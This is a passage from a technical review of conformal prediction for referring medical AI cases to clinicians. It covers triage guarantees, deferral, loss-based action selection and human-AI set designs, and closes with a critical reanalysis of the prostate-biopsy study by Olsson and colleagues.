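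This comparison makes the algorithm look somewhat better than it is, because part of the fall in false alarms came from flagging far fewer exams. The percentages imply that the single cut-off flagged about 520 exams, about 285 of them truly abnormal, while conformal triage labelled only about 160 high-risk, about 150 of them abnormal. Most of the other abnormal exams were presumably in the uncertain group, where a clinician would still have to find them, though the reduction in false alarms may make that worthwhile.

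A fairer comparison is with a rule that a neuroradiologist designed by hand. It classified an exam as positive if at least three slices had a probability of 0.9 or more, negative if at most one slice exceeded 0.6, and uncertain otherwise. On the smaller dataset, the rule had a positive predictive value of 92% and abstained on 17% of exams. On the larger one, its positive predictive value fell to 70%. Conformal triage matched or exceeded the rule's performance, and a hospital can rerun conformal triage when its patient population changes, without having an expert set new thresholds.

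On the carefully labelled dataset, however, conformal triage missed its target for the negative predictive value. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the calibration labels came from routine reports, which miss more abnormalities than the expert did. Too many calibration exams were therefore labelled "normal", which made the low-risk group look safer than it was. This is a serious problem because routine reports are the labels hospitals are most likely to have. With such labels, the guarantee is about agreement with the reports, and it applies to patients' true condition only if the reports are right.

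The guarantee can also be weak when disease is rare. If 5% of exams are abnormal, calling every exam normal gives a negative predictive value of 95%. A hospital would need a stricter target, and therefore many more calibration cases, before it could safely leave the low-risk exams unread. Angelopoulos and colleagues propose moving high-risk exams to the front of the reading queue, which is less risky than leaving exams unread.

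### Deferring cases before building sets

*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) presents D-CP, a method that first sends some cases to a person and then builds prediction sets only for the rest. D-CP addresses very large sets. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a standard network's prediction sets contained more than 15 labels for 20% of the images. Building all the sets first and then deferring the images with the largest ones would not ensure that the person could classify those images, and the remaining sets would lose their coverage guarantee.

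D-CP learns which cases to defer. The network has an extra output for "defer", and its training data include an expert's answers as well as the true labels. Training rewards it for deferring images that the expert classified correctly. Its decisions therefore depend on both how hard an image is for the model and how able the expert is, whereas the accept-or-refer rule depends only on the model.

D-CP then removes from the calibration set the cases that the policy would defer, and calculates the threshold from the rest. It uses this threshold to build prediction sets for the new cases that the policy keeps. Coverage holds among the kept cases because the same policy selected both the calibration cases and the new ones. A person still sees each kept case and chooses the final label.

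The sets shrink because the deferred cases tend to be those where the model gave the true label a low probability. Without them, a label needs a higher probability to enter the set, so fewer wrong labels are included. Babbar and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in four classes and an error level of 5%. Deferring the 15% of cases with the lowest probabilities for the true label reduced one example's set from three labels to one, with no change to the model. The simulation used the true labels to decide which cases to defer. These labels are unknown for new patients, so in practice the policy has to estimate which cases are hard.

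They also give a proof that the kept cases have fewer wrong labels per set if the model's average loss is lower on them. The proof has a gap because it assumes that a higher average probability for the true label also raises the low percentile that determines the threshold. That percentile may not rise if the policy keeps mostly easy cases and a few very hard ones.

In their experiments with a simulated expert who was right 70% of the time, deferring 20% of the CIFAR-100 images reduced the average set from 3.26 labels to 2.07 with the basic score. The model's accuracy on the kept images rose from 65% to 73%, and the combined accuracy of model and expert was 72%. Deferral also leaves fewer cases for calibration. They estimate that a 20% deferral rate requires about 25% more calibration cases to keep coverage equally stable.

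The 120 participants reported in the paper's abstract were spread over separate studies. In the first, 30 people recruited online classified 18 CIFAR-100 images. Half saw the model's top answer and half saw a prediction set. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but those who saw sets rated the AI as more useful and trustworthy.

A study with 60 participants and 15 images compared D-CP with ordinary prediction sets. Accuracy was 76% with D-CP and 67% with ordinary sets. On the 12 images that the policy kept, accuracy was 88% and 81%, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.058).

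The choice of images favoured D-CP. The researchers selected 12 kept images for which D-CP gave the smaller set and both sets contained the true label, and three deferred images for which the ordinary set omitted the true label. The experiment shows that smaller sets can help and misleading sets can harm, but not how often either happens in practice.

On the three deferred images, participants who saw the misleading sets chose a wrong label from them 93% of the time. Deferral removed that harmful suggestion, but participants who saw no suggestion still usually answered wrongly. The overall figures imply that they were right about 28% of the time, compared with about 11% for those who saw the sets.

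### Smaller sets and more singletons

The accept-or-refer rule saves work only on singletons, but most research on efficient conformal prediction tries to reduce the average number of labels. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, design a score that aims for more singletons at the same coverage. It aims to make the following sum as small as possible:

P(more than one label) + λ × average number of labels

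A large λ gives almost the same sets as the basic score. At λ = 0, only the share of singletons matters, and every patient gets either the single most likely label or a list of all labels. This happens because once a set has two labels, adding the rest improves coverage without reducing the share of singletons. The method then amounts to a cut-off on the highest probability, however many diagnoses there are. Wang and colleagues prefer a value in between, because a list of every diagnosis is of little use to the person who receives it.

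They tested the method on microscope images of human kidney cells in eight categories, with a coverage target of 95%:

| Method | Sets with more than one label | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic score | 78.8% | 2.6 |
| Singleton-optimized, intermediate λ | 63.8% | 2.8 |
| Singleton-optimized, λ = 0 | 56.2% | 4.9 |

Empty sets were extremely rare, so in 1,000 cases the basic score would give about 212 singletons, the intermediate version 362 and the pure version 438. A hospital that accepted every singleton would refer about 150 fewer of those cases with the intermediate version than with the basic score.

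Wang and colleagues do not report the error rate among the singletons, but for the pure version it can be calculated from the coverage. A list of all labels always contains the true one, so all of the roughly 50 misses must be among the 438 singletons, which makes 11.4% of the accepted labels wrong. With the basic score, some of the 50 misses are sets with several labels, which would go to a clinician who might notice that the true diagnosis is missing. Producing more singletons at the same coverage can therefore turn errors that a clinician might have caught into automated ones. Automated errors cannot exceed about 50 per 1,000 patients, but the pure version reaches this limit.

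With two diagnoses, the method offers no benefit unless the basic score produces empty sets. Both methods otherwise accept cases above the same cut-off.

Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, try to make prediction sets smaller by improving the classifier's probabilities. Their method makes several altered copies of each image, for example by cropping, flipping or rotating it. The classifier processes every copy, and the method combines the results using weights learned from labelled images. Conformal prediction then proceeds as usual. Coverage still holds because the method uses separate images for learning the weights (20% of the labelled data) and for calibration (the other 80%).

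The prediction sets became 10% to 14% smaller on average and up to 30% smaller in some tests. MIT's article *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* presents the method as a way to help doctors interpret chest X-rays, but the experiments used everyday photographs and images of wildlife and birds, not medical images. Some of the image alterations may not be suitable for medicine, since flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

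The effect on referrals is also unclear. On everyday photographs with 99% coverage, the average set shrank from 38 labels to 31, which is still far too many for the AI to act alone. The method corrected the model's top answer in only 3% of the sets that shrank. The improvement came mostly from moving the true label up a long list, for example from 200th place to 100th. The method also gave no consistent gain on the bird photographs. This may be because only 2,827 labelled images were available for learning the weights and calibrating, which is still more than many hospitals would have.

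Shanmugam and colleagues found that flipping a photograph horizontally changed the size of the prediction set for 75% of images at 99% coverage. If the same is true of medical images, and referral depends on set size, an irrelevant detail of how a technician took the picture could determine whether a patient sees a clinician.

### Choosing an action

A two-label set does not always require a referral. If both diagnoses call for the same urgent appointment, the hospital can book it without knowing which one is right. But a single-label set may be too risky to accept if a mistake would do serious harm. Some newer rules therefore use the prediction set to choose an action instead of a diagnosis.

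These rules need a table of losses, which states how bad each action would be for each true condition. Studies of chest X-rays have used this one:

| Action | If normal | If viral pneumonia | If COVID-19 | If lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| More tests | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the diagnoses in the prediction set. For the set {viral pneumonia, COVID-19}, the worst loss is 10 for no action, 7 for antibiotics, 7 for quarantine and 3 for more tests, so the patient gets more tests. The paper proves that this rule is optimal for someone who wants a good outcome with a chosen high probability and disregards the remaining cases.

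Those remaining cases can be the disastrous ones. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, add a penalty for diagnoses outside the set. Their method, risk-optimal conformal prediction, gives each action a loss of:

worst loss inside the set + ε × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

The second term applies only if the worst loss outside the prediction set is larger than the worst loss inside it. Take a patient with the singleton "normal" and an error level of 10%. With the table above, taking no action has a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 and ordering more tests has a loss of 6, so the patient gets no treatment. If leaving a sick patient untreated were ten times worse, taking no action would have a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Ordering more tests would still have a loss of 6, so the patient would get more tests despite the singleton.

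The full method also designs the prediction sets to reduce this loss. Wang and Dobriban tested it on public chest X-rays sorted into the table's four categories. With the original losses, it made fewer critical mistakes than the method of Kiyani and colleagues, but its average loss was slightly higher. Acting on the model's probabilities alone gave the lowest average loss but many more critical mistakes. When the researchers multiplied the losses for severe mismatches by ten, risk-optimal prediction almost eliminated critical mistakes. The losses from Kiyani and colleagues' method rose sharply at higher error levels.

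These results are experimental. Wang and Dobriban derive the best action by assuming that the set has the target coverage for every individual patient, which no useful method can ensure without further assumptions. The method guarantees coverage only on average across patients, and it guarantees no limit on the expected loss or the number of critical mistakes.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, add a limit of this kind. They define a severe-action error as a harmful action for a patient who has a severe condition, such as routine follow-up for melanoma. The rate counts only patients with severe conditions, so a large number of healthy patients cannot hide the errors. For each patient, the method examines every possible set of diagnoses and selects the one with the lowest value of:

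risk of the resulting action − β × probability of the set + γ × probability of a severe condition

The last term applies only if the set would lead to a harmful action. A larger β favours sets more likely to contain the true diagnosis, and a larger γ favours sets that lead to safer actions.

Varying β and γ gives 2,394 candidate policies for the chest X-rays. Li and Yu construct the candidates on one third of the calibration data, test their coverage on another third and their severe-action errors on the last. If a policy passes both tests, the method certifies it. If none does, the method reports the observed results of a fallback policy without a guarantee. It also tests each severe disease separately and makes no claim about a disease when the evidence is too weak.

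On COVID-19 radiographs, the method with the added penalty had an average severe-action error rate of 0.54% over ten random divisions of the calibration data, compared with 4.68% for risk-optimal prediction. But the average modelled loss tripled from 0.391 to 1.181, because more patients received unnecessary tests or treatment. The average prediction set grew from 1.02 labels to 1.73. Li and Yu caution that the two methods also used the calibration data differently, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

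Some simpler methods did about as well as the new one. One that calibrated the actions directly, without prediction sets, had 0.30% severe-action errors and a loss of 1.360, which was not significantly different from the new method's. On skin lesions, giving every patient the same safe action led to no severe-action errors and a loss of 1.249, compared with 0.66% and 1.530 for the new method. Singleton-optimized sets had the same severe-action error rate as the basic score on the radiographs (4.86%) and a higher rate on the skin lesions (1.66% compared with 0.57%).

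The work may be most useful for showing how much evidence a safety claim needs. The skin-lesion data for the safety test included 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, and the selected policy made no severe-action errors on them. Li and Yu still did not certify an error rate below 5% for this disease, because the true rate could have been as high as 21.6%. This upper limit is high partly because they tested hundreds of policies and had to allow for one passing by luck. But even a single test at 95% confidence would have given a limit of 6.9%. With their correction, certification would have required 199 cases without an error.

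For all severe conditions together, Li and Yu certified the 5% limit for the radiographs and the skin lesions. They could not certify a 1% limit for any dataset. On the radiographs, that would have required at least 1,233 severe cases without an error, but only 366 were available.

Li and Yu also added referral to a clinician as a possible action for the radiographs. The modelled loss fell from 1.08 to between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on the loss assumed for a referral. The division of work between AI and clinicians depended heavily on this assumption. The policy referred every patient when the assumed loss was 0.3 and 22% of patients when it was 0.7. A single respiratory clinician had specified the other losses for the radiographs, and nobody has validated them against patients' outcomes.

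### Comparing the guarantees

All of these guarantees require calibration cases that represent future patients. They differ in what they promise and in how much other information they need:

| Rule | Guarantee | Patients it applies to | Data needed beyond an ordinary calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept-or-refer | Coverage | All, on average | None |
| Conformal triage | Positive and negative predictive value | High-risk and low-risk groups | Enough cases in each group for the binomial test |
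| D-CP | Coverage | Those the policy keeps | An expert's answers for training, and extra calibration cases |
| Singleton-optimized sets | Coverage | All, on average | Labelled cases for choosing λ |
| Test-time augmentation | Coverage | All, on average | Labelled cases for learning the weights |
| Risk-optimal prediction | Coverage | All, on average | A table of losses |
| Harm-constrained prediction (Li and Yu) | Coverage and a limit on severe-action errors, if the tests pass | All for coverage, severe cases for errors | A table of losses, and hundreds of severe cases |

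Conformal triage comes closest to what a hospital needs to leave the AI's answers unreviewed, because it is the only one of these rules that guarantees the accuracy of accepted diagnoses. But it does not limit the share of sick patients whom the AI misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have cancer and the AI places 600 patients in the low-risk group. A negative predictive value of 95% allows 30 errors in that group, so it could include all 20 cancers. A 5% limit on severe-action errors would allow only one of the 20 to receive a harmful action. But that limit does not restrict false alarms, so a policy that sent all 980 healthy patients for urgent tests could still meet it.

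Most of these rules also don't account for how well clinicians handle the cases they receive. Conformal triage counts no errors in its uncertain group, and Li and Yu treat referral as harmless. D-CP uses an expert's past answers, but people still got most of the deferred images wrong in its experiment.

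## Designs in which the clinician works from the set

A clinician who receives a referred case can also receive its prediction set. Researchers have proposed the six designs below for using the set, and the evidence for them comes mostly from simulations. Only CONFGUIDE, which generates arguments about possible findings on chest X-rays, has results on real medical images, and its main experiment used language models in place of doctors. Two others were tested on synthetic patient records, and the remaining three only on everyday photographs and artificial data.

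### Choosing only from the set

The simplest design requires the clinician to pick a diagnosis from the prediction set. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed this rule because ordinary AI advice helps only people who know when to trust it. Someone who may also answer from outside the set has to judge when the set is wrong, and one who judges badly may do worse than with no help. Straitouri and colleagues would still let an expert switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

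The choice of error level involves a trade-off. A higher error level makes the sets smaller, which removes wrong answers that the clinician might have chosen. But it also removes the true diagnosis more often, and the clinician is then certain to be wrong. Overall accuracy is therefore coverage multiplied by the clinician's accuracy when the set contains the true diagnosis. These invented figures are for a clinician who is right 70% of the time without help:

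| Error level | Coverage | Accuracy when the set contains the true diagnosis | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 75% | 74% |
| 5% | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| 15% | 85% | 91% | 77% |

Straitouri and colleagues search for the best error level by comparing every possible threshold. The threshold is always one of the calibration scores, so 1,200 calibration cases give at most 1,200 thresholds to compare. The method estimates the expert's accuracy with each threshold on separate labelled cases, subtracts a margin for sampling error and picks the highest result. With 1,200 cases and 90% confidence, the margin is about 6.3 percentage points, so the theory guarantees only that the expert's accuracy with the chosen threshold is within 12.5 points of the best achievable. In simulations, the search came much closer to the best. It gives up the usual coverage guarantee, which requires an error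 level chosen independently of the calibration data.

Testing an expert with every possible set would take too long, so the method predicts the expert's choices from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the expert gives each answer for each true label. Suppose a doctor who sees a melanoma calls it melanoma 60% of the time, a mole 30% and a keratosis 10%. The method assumes that removing an option doesn't change the doctor's relative preference between the others. The doctor would then be right 86% of the time (60/70) when choosing from {melanoma, keratosis} and 67% of the time (60/90) when choosing from {melanoma, mole}. Real choices can break this assumption, for example if a doctor who would have said "mole" always switches to "keratosis" when "mole" is missing.

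Straitouri and colleagues tested the design on CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with about 50 human answers per photograph. They simulated the expert, so no real person used the system. With the best classifier, which was 96.4% accurate alone, the expert's accuracy rose from 94.7% to 99.0%. On artificial data with ten labels, an expert and a classifier that were each right half the time reached 68% accuracy together. More accurate experts did best with larger sets, because a shorter list helped them less and leaving out the correct label hurt their accuracy more.

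These gains may not carry over to referred cases. In one test, the researchers simulated an expert who benefited from a set only if it contained the true label alone. The system still improved accuracy on the photographs, because many sets met that condition. Under the accept-or-refer rule, the AI decides single-label cases itself, so the clinician would never see those sets. Restricting such an expert to a set with several labels could only do harm, by forcing an error whenever the true label was missing. If there are only two possible diagnoses, a two-label set doesn't restrict the clinician's choice, and an empty set leaves nothing to choose from.

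### Fitting the set to the expert's mistakes

Conformal prediction usually builds a set by adding labels in order of the classifier's probabilities, regardless of which labels a person tends to confuse. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) show that the resulting sets are often not the best ones for a person who must choose from them. They keep the requirement to choose from the set because people in an earlier experiment did worse when they could answer from outside it.

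In their example, a case has a 40% chance of being A, 35% of being B and 25% of being C. When the answer is A, the expert guesses among the labels offered. When it is B or C, the expert chooses the right label 60% of the time and A the other 40%. With all three labels, the expert is right 49% of the time. With only B and C, the expert is right whenever the answer is either of them, so accuracy rises to 60%. A conformal predictor that ranks labels by probability cannot return {B, C}, because it adds A, the most probable label, first.

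This improvement would be hard to accept in medicine. The answer is A in 40% of such cases, and an expert who must choose from {B, C} will get all of them wrong. Average accuracy counts all errors equally, so the method could remove a dangerous disease from the set because doctors find it hard to recognise.

Finding the best set is also computationally hard, because the number of possible sets doubles with each extra label. There are 65,535 non-empty sets for 16 labels and more than a million billion for 50. De Toni and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no fast method can solve every instance unless P = NP, an open question in computer science. In the worst case, even a good approximation can't be found quickly.

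They propose a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time. It works in rounds, considering only the classifier's most probable label in the first round, the top two in the second, and so on. Each round starts with an empty set and adds these labels one at a time, always choosing the one that gives the highest estimated accuracy, until it has added them all. The algorithm returns the set with the highest estimated accuracy from any step of any round. Each round ends with a set that conformal prediction could have produced, so the greedy set's estimated accuracy is never lower than a conformal set's. These estimates rely on the same kind of confusion matrix as before, and the greedy sets have no coverage guarantee.

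Greedy sets were only slightly better than conformal sets on ImageNet-16H, a collection of photographs in 16 classes with added visual noise. At the highest noise level, a simulated expert was right 60.3% of the time alone, 86.0% with the best conformal sets and 87.4% with greedy sets. At the lowest noise level, the expert was right 95.7% of the time with either the best conformal sets or greedy sets. The greedy algorithm also used the exact model that generated the expert's answers, an advantage it would not have in a hospital.

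In one experiment on artificial data, the greedy sets were larger on average than the conformal ones, but they included both the true label and the wrong label most often chosen in its place only a third to half as often. A longer list of diagnoses that are easy to tell apart may therefore help a clinician more than a short list of similar ones.

### Building the list together

A clinician can also make a list first and let the AI revise it. In the design that Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, propose, the AI may remove diagnoses from the list or add new ones, subject to two conditions. If H is the clinician's list, C the final set and Y the true diagnosis, these are:

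P(Y ∉ C | Y ∈ H) ≤ ε

P(Y ∈ C | Y ∉ H) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits harm by allowing the AI to remove the true diagnosis in at most a share ε of the cases where the clinician listed it. The second requires the AI to be useful by adding the true diagnosis in at least a share 1 − δ of the cases where the clinician missed it. Suppose the clinician's lists contain the true diagnosis for 80 of 100 patients, with ε at 5% and δ at 30%. The final sets should then contain it for at least 76 of those 80 patients and 14 of the other 20, 90 in total.

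Noorani and colleagues prove that the smallest sets meeting both conditions use two thresholds for including a diagnosis, one for diagnoses on the clinician's list and one for all others. The method divides the calibration cases by whether the clinician listed the true diagnosis and calculates a threshold from each group. The hospital therefore needs a clinician's list for every calibration case, and if its clinicians are skilled, few cases are available to calculate the second threshold. If their lists include the true diagnosis in 90% of 500 calibration cases, only 50 remain.

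The medical test used DDXPlus, a dataset of synthetic patient records. No clinician wrote the lists. The "human" list was the top one or two diagnoses from a rule-based diagnostic system, and a language model supplied the AI's probabilities. The table gives coverage and the average number of diagnoses per set:

| AI model and length of the human list | Human list alone | AI alone | Joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
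| GPT-5, one diagnosis | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.76 | 91%, 1.59 |
| GPT-5, two diagnoses | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 |
| GPT-4o, one diagnosis | 71%, 1.00 | 88%, 4.64 | 90%, 2.84 |
| GPT-4o, two diagnoses | 87%, 1.95 | 90%, 9.12 | 93%, 3.14 |

With GPT-5, the joint sets were only slightly smaller than those the model produced alone. The human list helped the weaker GPT-4o much more, but its joint sets were longer than the original lists. The test measured whether the set contained the true diagnosis, not whether a doctor would have picked it.

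Clinicians may change how they write their lists once they learn what the AI is good at, and the calibration cases then no longer represent new ones. For this situation, Noorani and colleagues offer a version that adjusts its thresholds after every case. It loosens a threshold when the set misses the true diagnosis and tightens it slightly when the set includes the diagnosis. In the long run, both error rates reach their targets even if the cases aren't exchangeable. But this version needs the true diagnosis after each case, which a hospital may not have for weeks, if ever.

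*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to a conversation. In each round, the user gives a list and a message, and the AI replies with a prediction set and a message. The user decides when to stop and can also define what counts as harm. For example, a strict rule might protect any diagnosis that the clinician has listed at least once, while a looser rule might protect only a diagnosis that was on the last two lists.

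The thresholds stay fixed during a conversation and change only between cases. After T cases, the harm rate exceeds its target by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), where η is the size of each adjustment. With an η of 0.05, this bound is 21 percentage points after 100 cases and 2.1 points after 1,000, so the guarantee is weak for the first few hundred cases. The harm rate is a share of all cases, including those where the clinician missed the right diagnosis. If clinicians list the right diagnosis half the time, the AI can omit it in 10% of the cases where they listed it and still meet a 5% limit.

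In the medical test of this version, language models played both the doctor and the assistant, again with synthetic patient records. In a second test, 50 people recruited online each did 20 trials in which they saw an image briefly and estimated how many shapes it contained by giving a range of three numbers. They then saw the AI's prediction set and could revise their answer. With one version of the assistant, participants whose first range included the correct number dropped it in 35.3% of trials when the AI's set omitted it and 5.1% when the set included it. With another version, participants whose first range missed the correct number added it in 35.8% of trials when the AI's set included it and 6.4% when it did not.

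Difficult images could explain part of these differences, because they can mislead both the person and the AI. Stronger evidence comes from randomly assigning participants to assistants with different limits. Those whose assistant had a looser limit on harm abandoned correct answers more often, so a limit on the AI's sets can affect people's final answers, at least when they are counting shapes.

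### Combining several experts

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses the prediction set to choose which experts should decide a case. Each expert first gives an answer without seeing the set. The method drops anyone whose answer is not in the set, then uses the remaining answers and each expert's confusion matrix to estimate the most likely label. It keeps the experts whose answers best support that label. These experts choose again, now only from the set, and a majority vote usually decides the final answer.

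In simulations based on human answers to the CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H photographs, these groups were more accurate than random groups or groups chosen to favour the majority's answer. The theory assumes that the experts answer independently. Paat and Shen's proof that prediction sets improve the guaranteed accuracy of such a team also assumes that the sets never omit the true label, although real sets sometimes do.

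The design is a poor match for a referral system meant to save clinicians' time, because every expert must examine the case before the method can choose among them. Another weakness is that if the set omits the true diagnosis, the method drops every clinician who initially recognised it.

### Arguments for and against each finding

A chest X-ray can show several problems at once, so the AI has to list every finding that may be present. In *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance*, Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) present CONFGUIDE, which makes such a list and writes short arguments for and against each finding. They hope that seeing both sides will make doctors less likely to accept the AI's suggestions without checking them.

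CONFGUIDE limits the false-negative rate, which is the share of a patient's true findings that the list omits, averaged over patients. It uses conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction to errors other than a missed label. The method lowers the entry requirement until the calibration cases satisfy:

(sum of the patients' false-negative rates + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ chosen limit

Here n is the number of calibration cases. The 1 added to the numerator allows for the worst case for the new patient, a list that omits every true finding.

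Banerjee and colleagues used real images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, with 202 for calibration and 500 for testing. The images had 14 possible labels, including "no finding" and "support devices". The lists were allowed to omit an average of up to 45% of a patient's true findings, and they omitted 43% in the test. A limit of 10% to 15% would have put more than 11 labels on the average list, compared with about seven at 45%. Banerjee and colleagues chose 45% because small changes around that value hardly affected the results. That limit is very high for a system meant to avoid overlooking disease, especially as the decision-makers could not review findings missing from the list.

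A medical language model, MedGemma, wrote the arguments, and two general models played the doctor. Each one judged the listed findings with and without the written guidance. The table's final column is the F1 score, which combines the other two measures:

| Decision-maker | Accepted findings that were real | Real findings accepted | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (every listed finding accepted) | 24.9% | 65.0% | 36.1 |
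| GPT-4o-mini without guidance | 40.8% | 55.6% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini with guidance | 44.3% | 59.4% | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-VL without guidance | 32.0% | 62.6% | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-VL with guidance | 41.1% | 60.6% | 48.9 |

The guidance raised the F1 score for both simulated doctors, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL. GPT-4o-mini accepted more real findings and fewer false alarms. Qwen3-VL accepted far fewer false alarms but also missed slightly more real findings. Both did badly on collapsed lung, an urgent condition. The lists included eight of the nine true cases, but with guidance both models rejected all eight. Two clinicians also tried the system, making 15 decisions each. Banerjee and colleagues report that it helped with some findings and not with others, and that reliable conclusions require a much larger study.

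### Whether probabilities would serve better

All six designs assume that a list of diagnoses is a useful basis for a decision. Hullman and colleagues question this using decision theory, which judges a choice by its expected loss given what the person knew, not by how the case turned out. Someone who wants the lowest average loss can identify the best action from calibrated probabilities, but not from a prediction set alone, because the set doesn't show how likely each diagnosis is.

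A doctor who sees only the prediction set cannot distinguish between patients who have the same set but need different treatment. Suppose two patients both receive the set {viral pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia}, but the probability of bacterial pneumonia is 20% for the first and 60% for the second. Suppose also that unnecessary antibiotics have a loss of 1, an untreated bacterial infection has a loss of 3, and the correct choice has no loss. For the first patient, the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 with antibiotics and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 without, so it is better to wait. For the second, the expected losses are 0.4 with antibiotics and 1.8 without, so it is better to treat.

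Doctors who interpret the same set differently can also make different decisions. Hullman and colleagues give an example with three conditions, A, B and C, whose prior probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A doctor who sees the set {B, C} with 95% coverage might divide the 95% between B and C in proportion to their prior probabilities, which gives about 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A. Another doctor might ignore the priors and treat B and C as equally likely. Neither interpretation is reliable, and the first doctor wrongly treats the average coverage as a probability for this patient.

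Probabilities, like coverage, reflect only the information the model had. A model may correctly find that 20% of lesions with a certain appearance are melanomas, but the probability is different for a patient whose lesion has doubled in size in a month. A doctor who knows about the growth may make a worse decision by following the 20% figure than by ignoring it. If the doctor has no information beyond the model's, Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best decisions on average, although liability may still require a doctor. Accurate probabilities are also hard to obtain when there are many possible diagnoses, because the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of diagnoses.

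*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, which appeared a month before the critique, gives the main theoretical defence of prediction sets. It applies to people who want to avoid bad outcomes. Suppose a hospital wants to promise each patient a minimum quality of outcome, keep that promise for 95% of patients and make the promised minimum as high as possible on average. The paper proves that even a hospital that knew every true probability could do no better at this than to take a well-designed prediction set and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that set.

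Under this rule, both patients in the pneumonia example get antibiotics, because the worst possible loss is 1 with treatment and 3 without it. For the first patient, treatment raises the expected loss from 0.6 to 0.8 but rules out the loss of 3.

The proof applies only to prediction sets that suit a particular table of losses, so two clinicians who weigh side effects differently may need different sets for the same patient. The best sets also give less coverage to patients for whom guarding against one more diagnosis would require a much worse treatment, so some patients can have low coverage by design.

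Hullman and colleagues accept that avoiding the worst outcome may be a reasonable goal in diagnosis and treatment, but they doubt that doctors can always rank actions by their worst-case loss when they first see a prediction set. They don't recommend abandoning these sets, because people often don't make ideal use of probabilities either.

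## Tests on stored patient data

Tests on past cases with known diagnoses can show how many patients the accept-or-refer rule would leave to the AI and how many of the accepted labels would be wrong. Many papers report only coverage and prediction set size, so readers have to work out the singleton error rate themselves.

### Detecting prostate cancer

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) is an early large test. For training and calibration, it used digital images of 7,788 needle biopsies from 1,192 men in STHLM3, a prostate cancer screening trial of men aged 50 to 69 in Stockholm. One experienced pathologist, Lars Egevad, had graded all 7,788. Olsson and colleagues trained neural networks on 6,951 of the images and used the other 837, from 123 men, as the calibration set.

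The main test involved 794 biopsies from another 123 men, prepared in the same laboratory and scanned on the same machines. Without conformal prediction, the AI missed 10 cancers and raised 4 false alarms. With class-wise calibration and a confidence level of 99.9%, 618 biopsies got a correct singleton, 175 got a set with both "benign" and "cancer", and one cancer got the singleton "benign". No set was empty. The accept-or-refer rule would therefore have sent 22% of the biopsies to a pathologist.

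The paper gives the error rate as 1 in 794, but only 619 biopsies had singletons, so the singleton error rate was 1 in 619, or 0.16%. All 303 accepted "cancer" labels were right, as were 315 of the 316 accepted "benign" labels. This is a very good result, but one error is too few for a precise estimate. The true singleton error rate is below about 0.8% with 95% confidence, though this limit should be somewhat higher because each man contributed several biopsies.

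Much of this result is due to the accuracy of the underlying AI, which was right about 98% of the biopsies before any referral. Mehrtens and colleagues object to this use of singletons for that reason. Olsson and colleagues also compare their 0.1% error rate with the 2% that earlier studies reported for pathologists. The comparison favors the AI because its error rate excludes the 22% of biopsies with the least certain predictions.

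The calibration set was too small to support the 99.9% confidence level. At that level, the standard formula needs at least 999 biopsies for each diagnosis. The set contained 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, so the formula would have referred every biopsy.

Olsson and colleagues got single-label predictions because the calculation they describe differs slightly from the standard one. For each label, they computed a p-value, the proportion of calibration cases with that diagnosis whose scores were more extreme than the new biopsy's, and included the label if the p-value was above 0.1%. The standard version also counts the new biopsy, which adds 1 to both the number of extreme cases and the total. Its p-value therefore can't fall below 1/472 (0.21%) for "benign" or 1/367 (0.27%) for "cancer", so it could not have excluded either label at the 0.1% threshold. Without the extra 1, the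 p-value is zero when the new score is more extreme than every calibration score for that diagnosis, and the label is excluded.

The worst calibration case for each diagnosis in effect determined the threshold, and any confidence level from 99.8% upwards would have produced the same prediction sets. With such a threshold, the guaranteed average coverage is 471/472 (99.79%) for benign biopsies and 366/367 (99.73%) for cancers. The sets may therefore omit the true label two or three times as often as the stated confidence level suggests. At that higher rate, about two misses would be expected among the 794 test biopsies, so the one observed miss is consistent with both that rate and the stated level.

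The hospital's single calibration set could also be unrepresentative by chance, the problem Kladny and colleagues raise. If its 366 cancer biopsies were independent, there would be a 5% chance that the prediction sets omit "cancer" for more than 0.8% of future cancers. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 837 calibration biopsies came from only 123 men.

### Harder diagnoses

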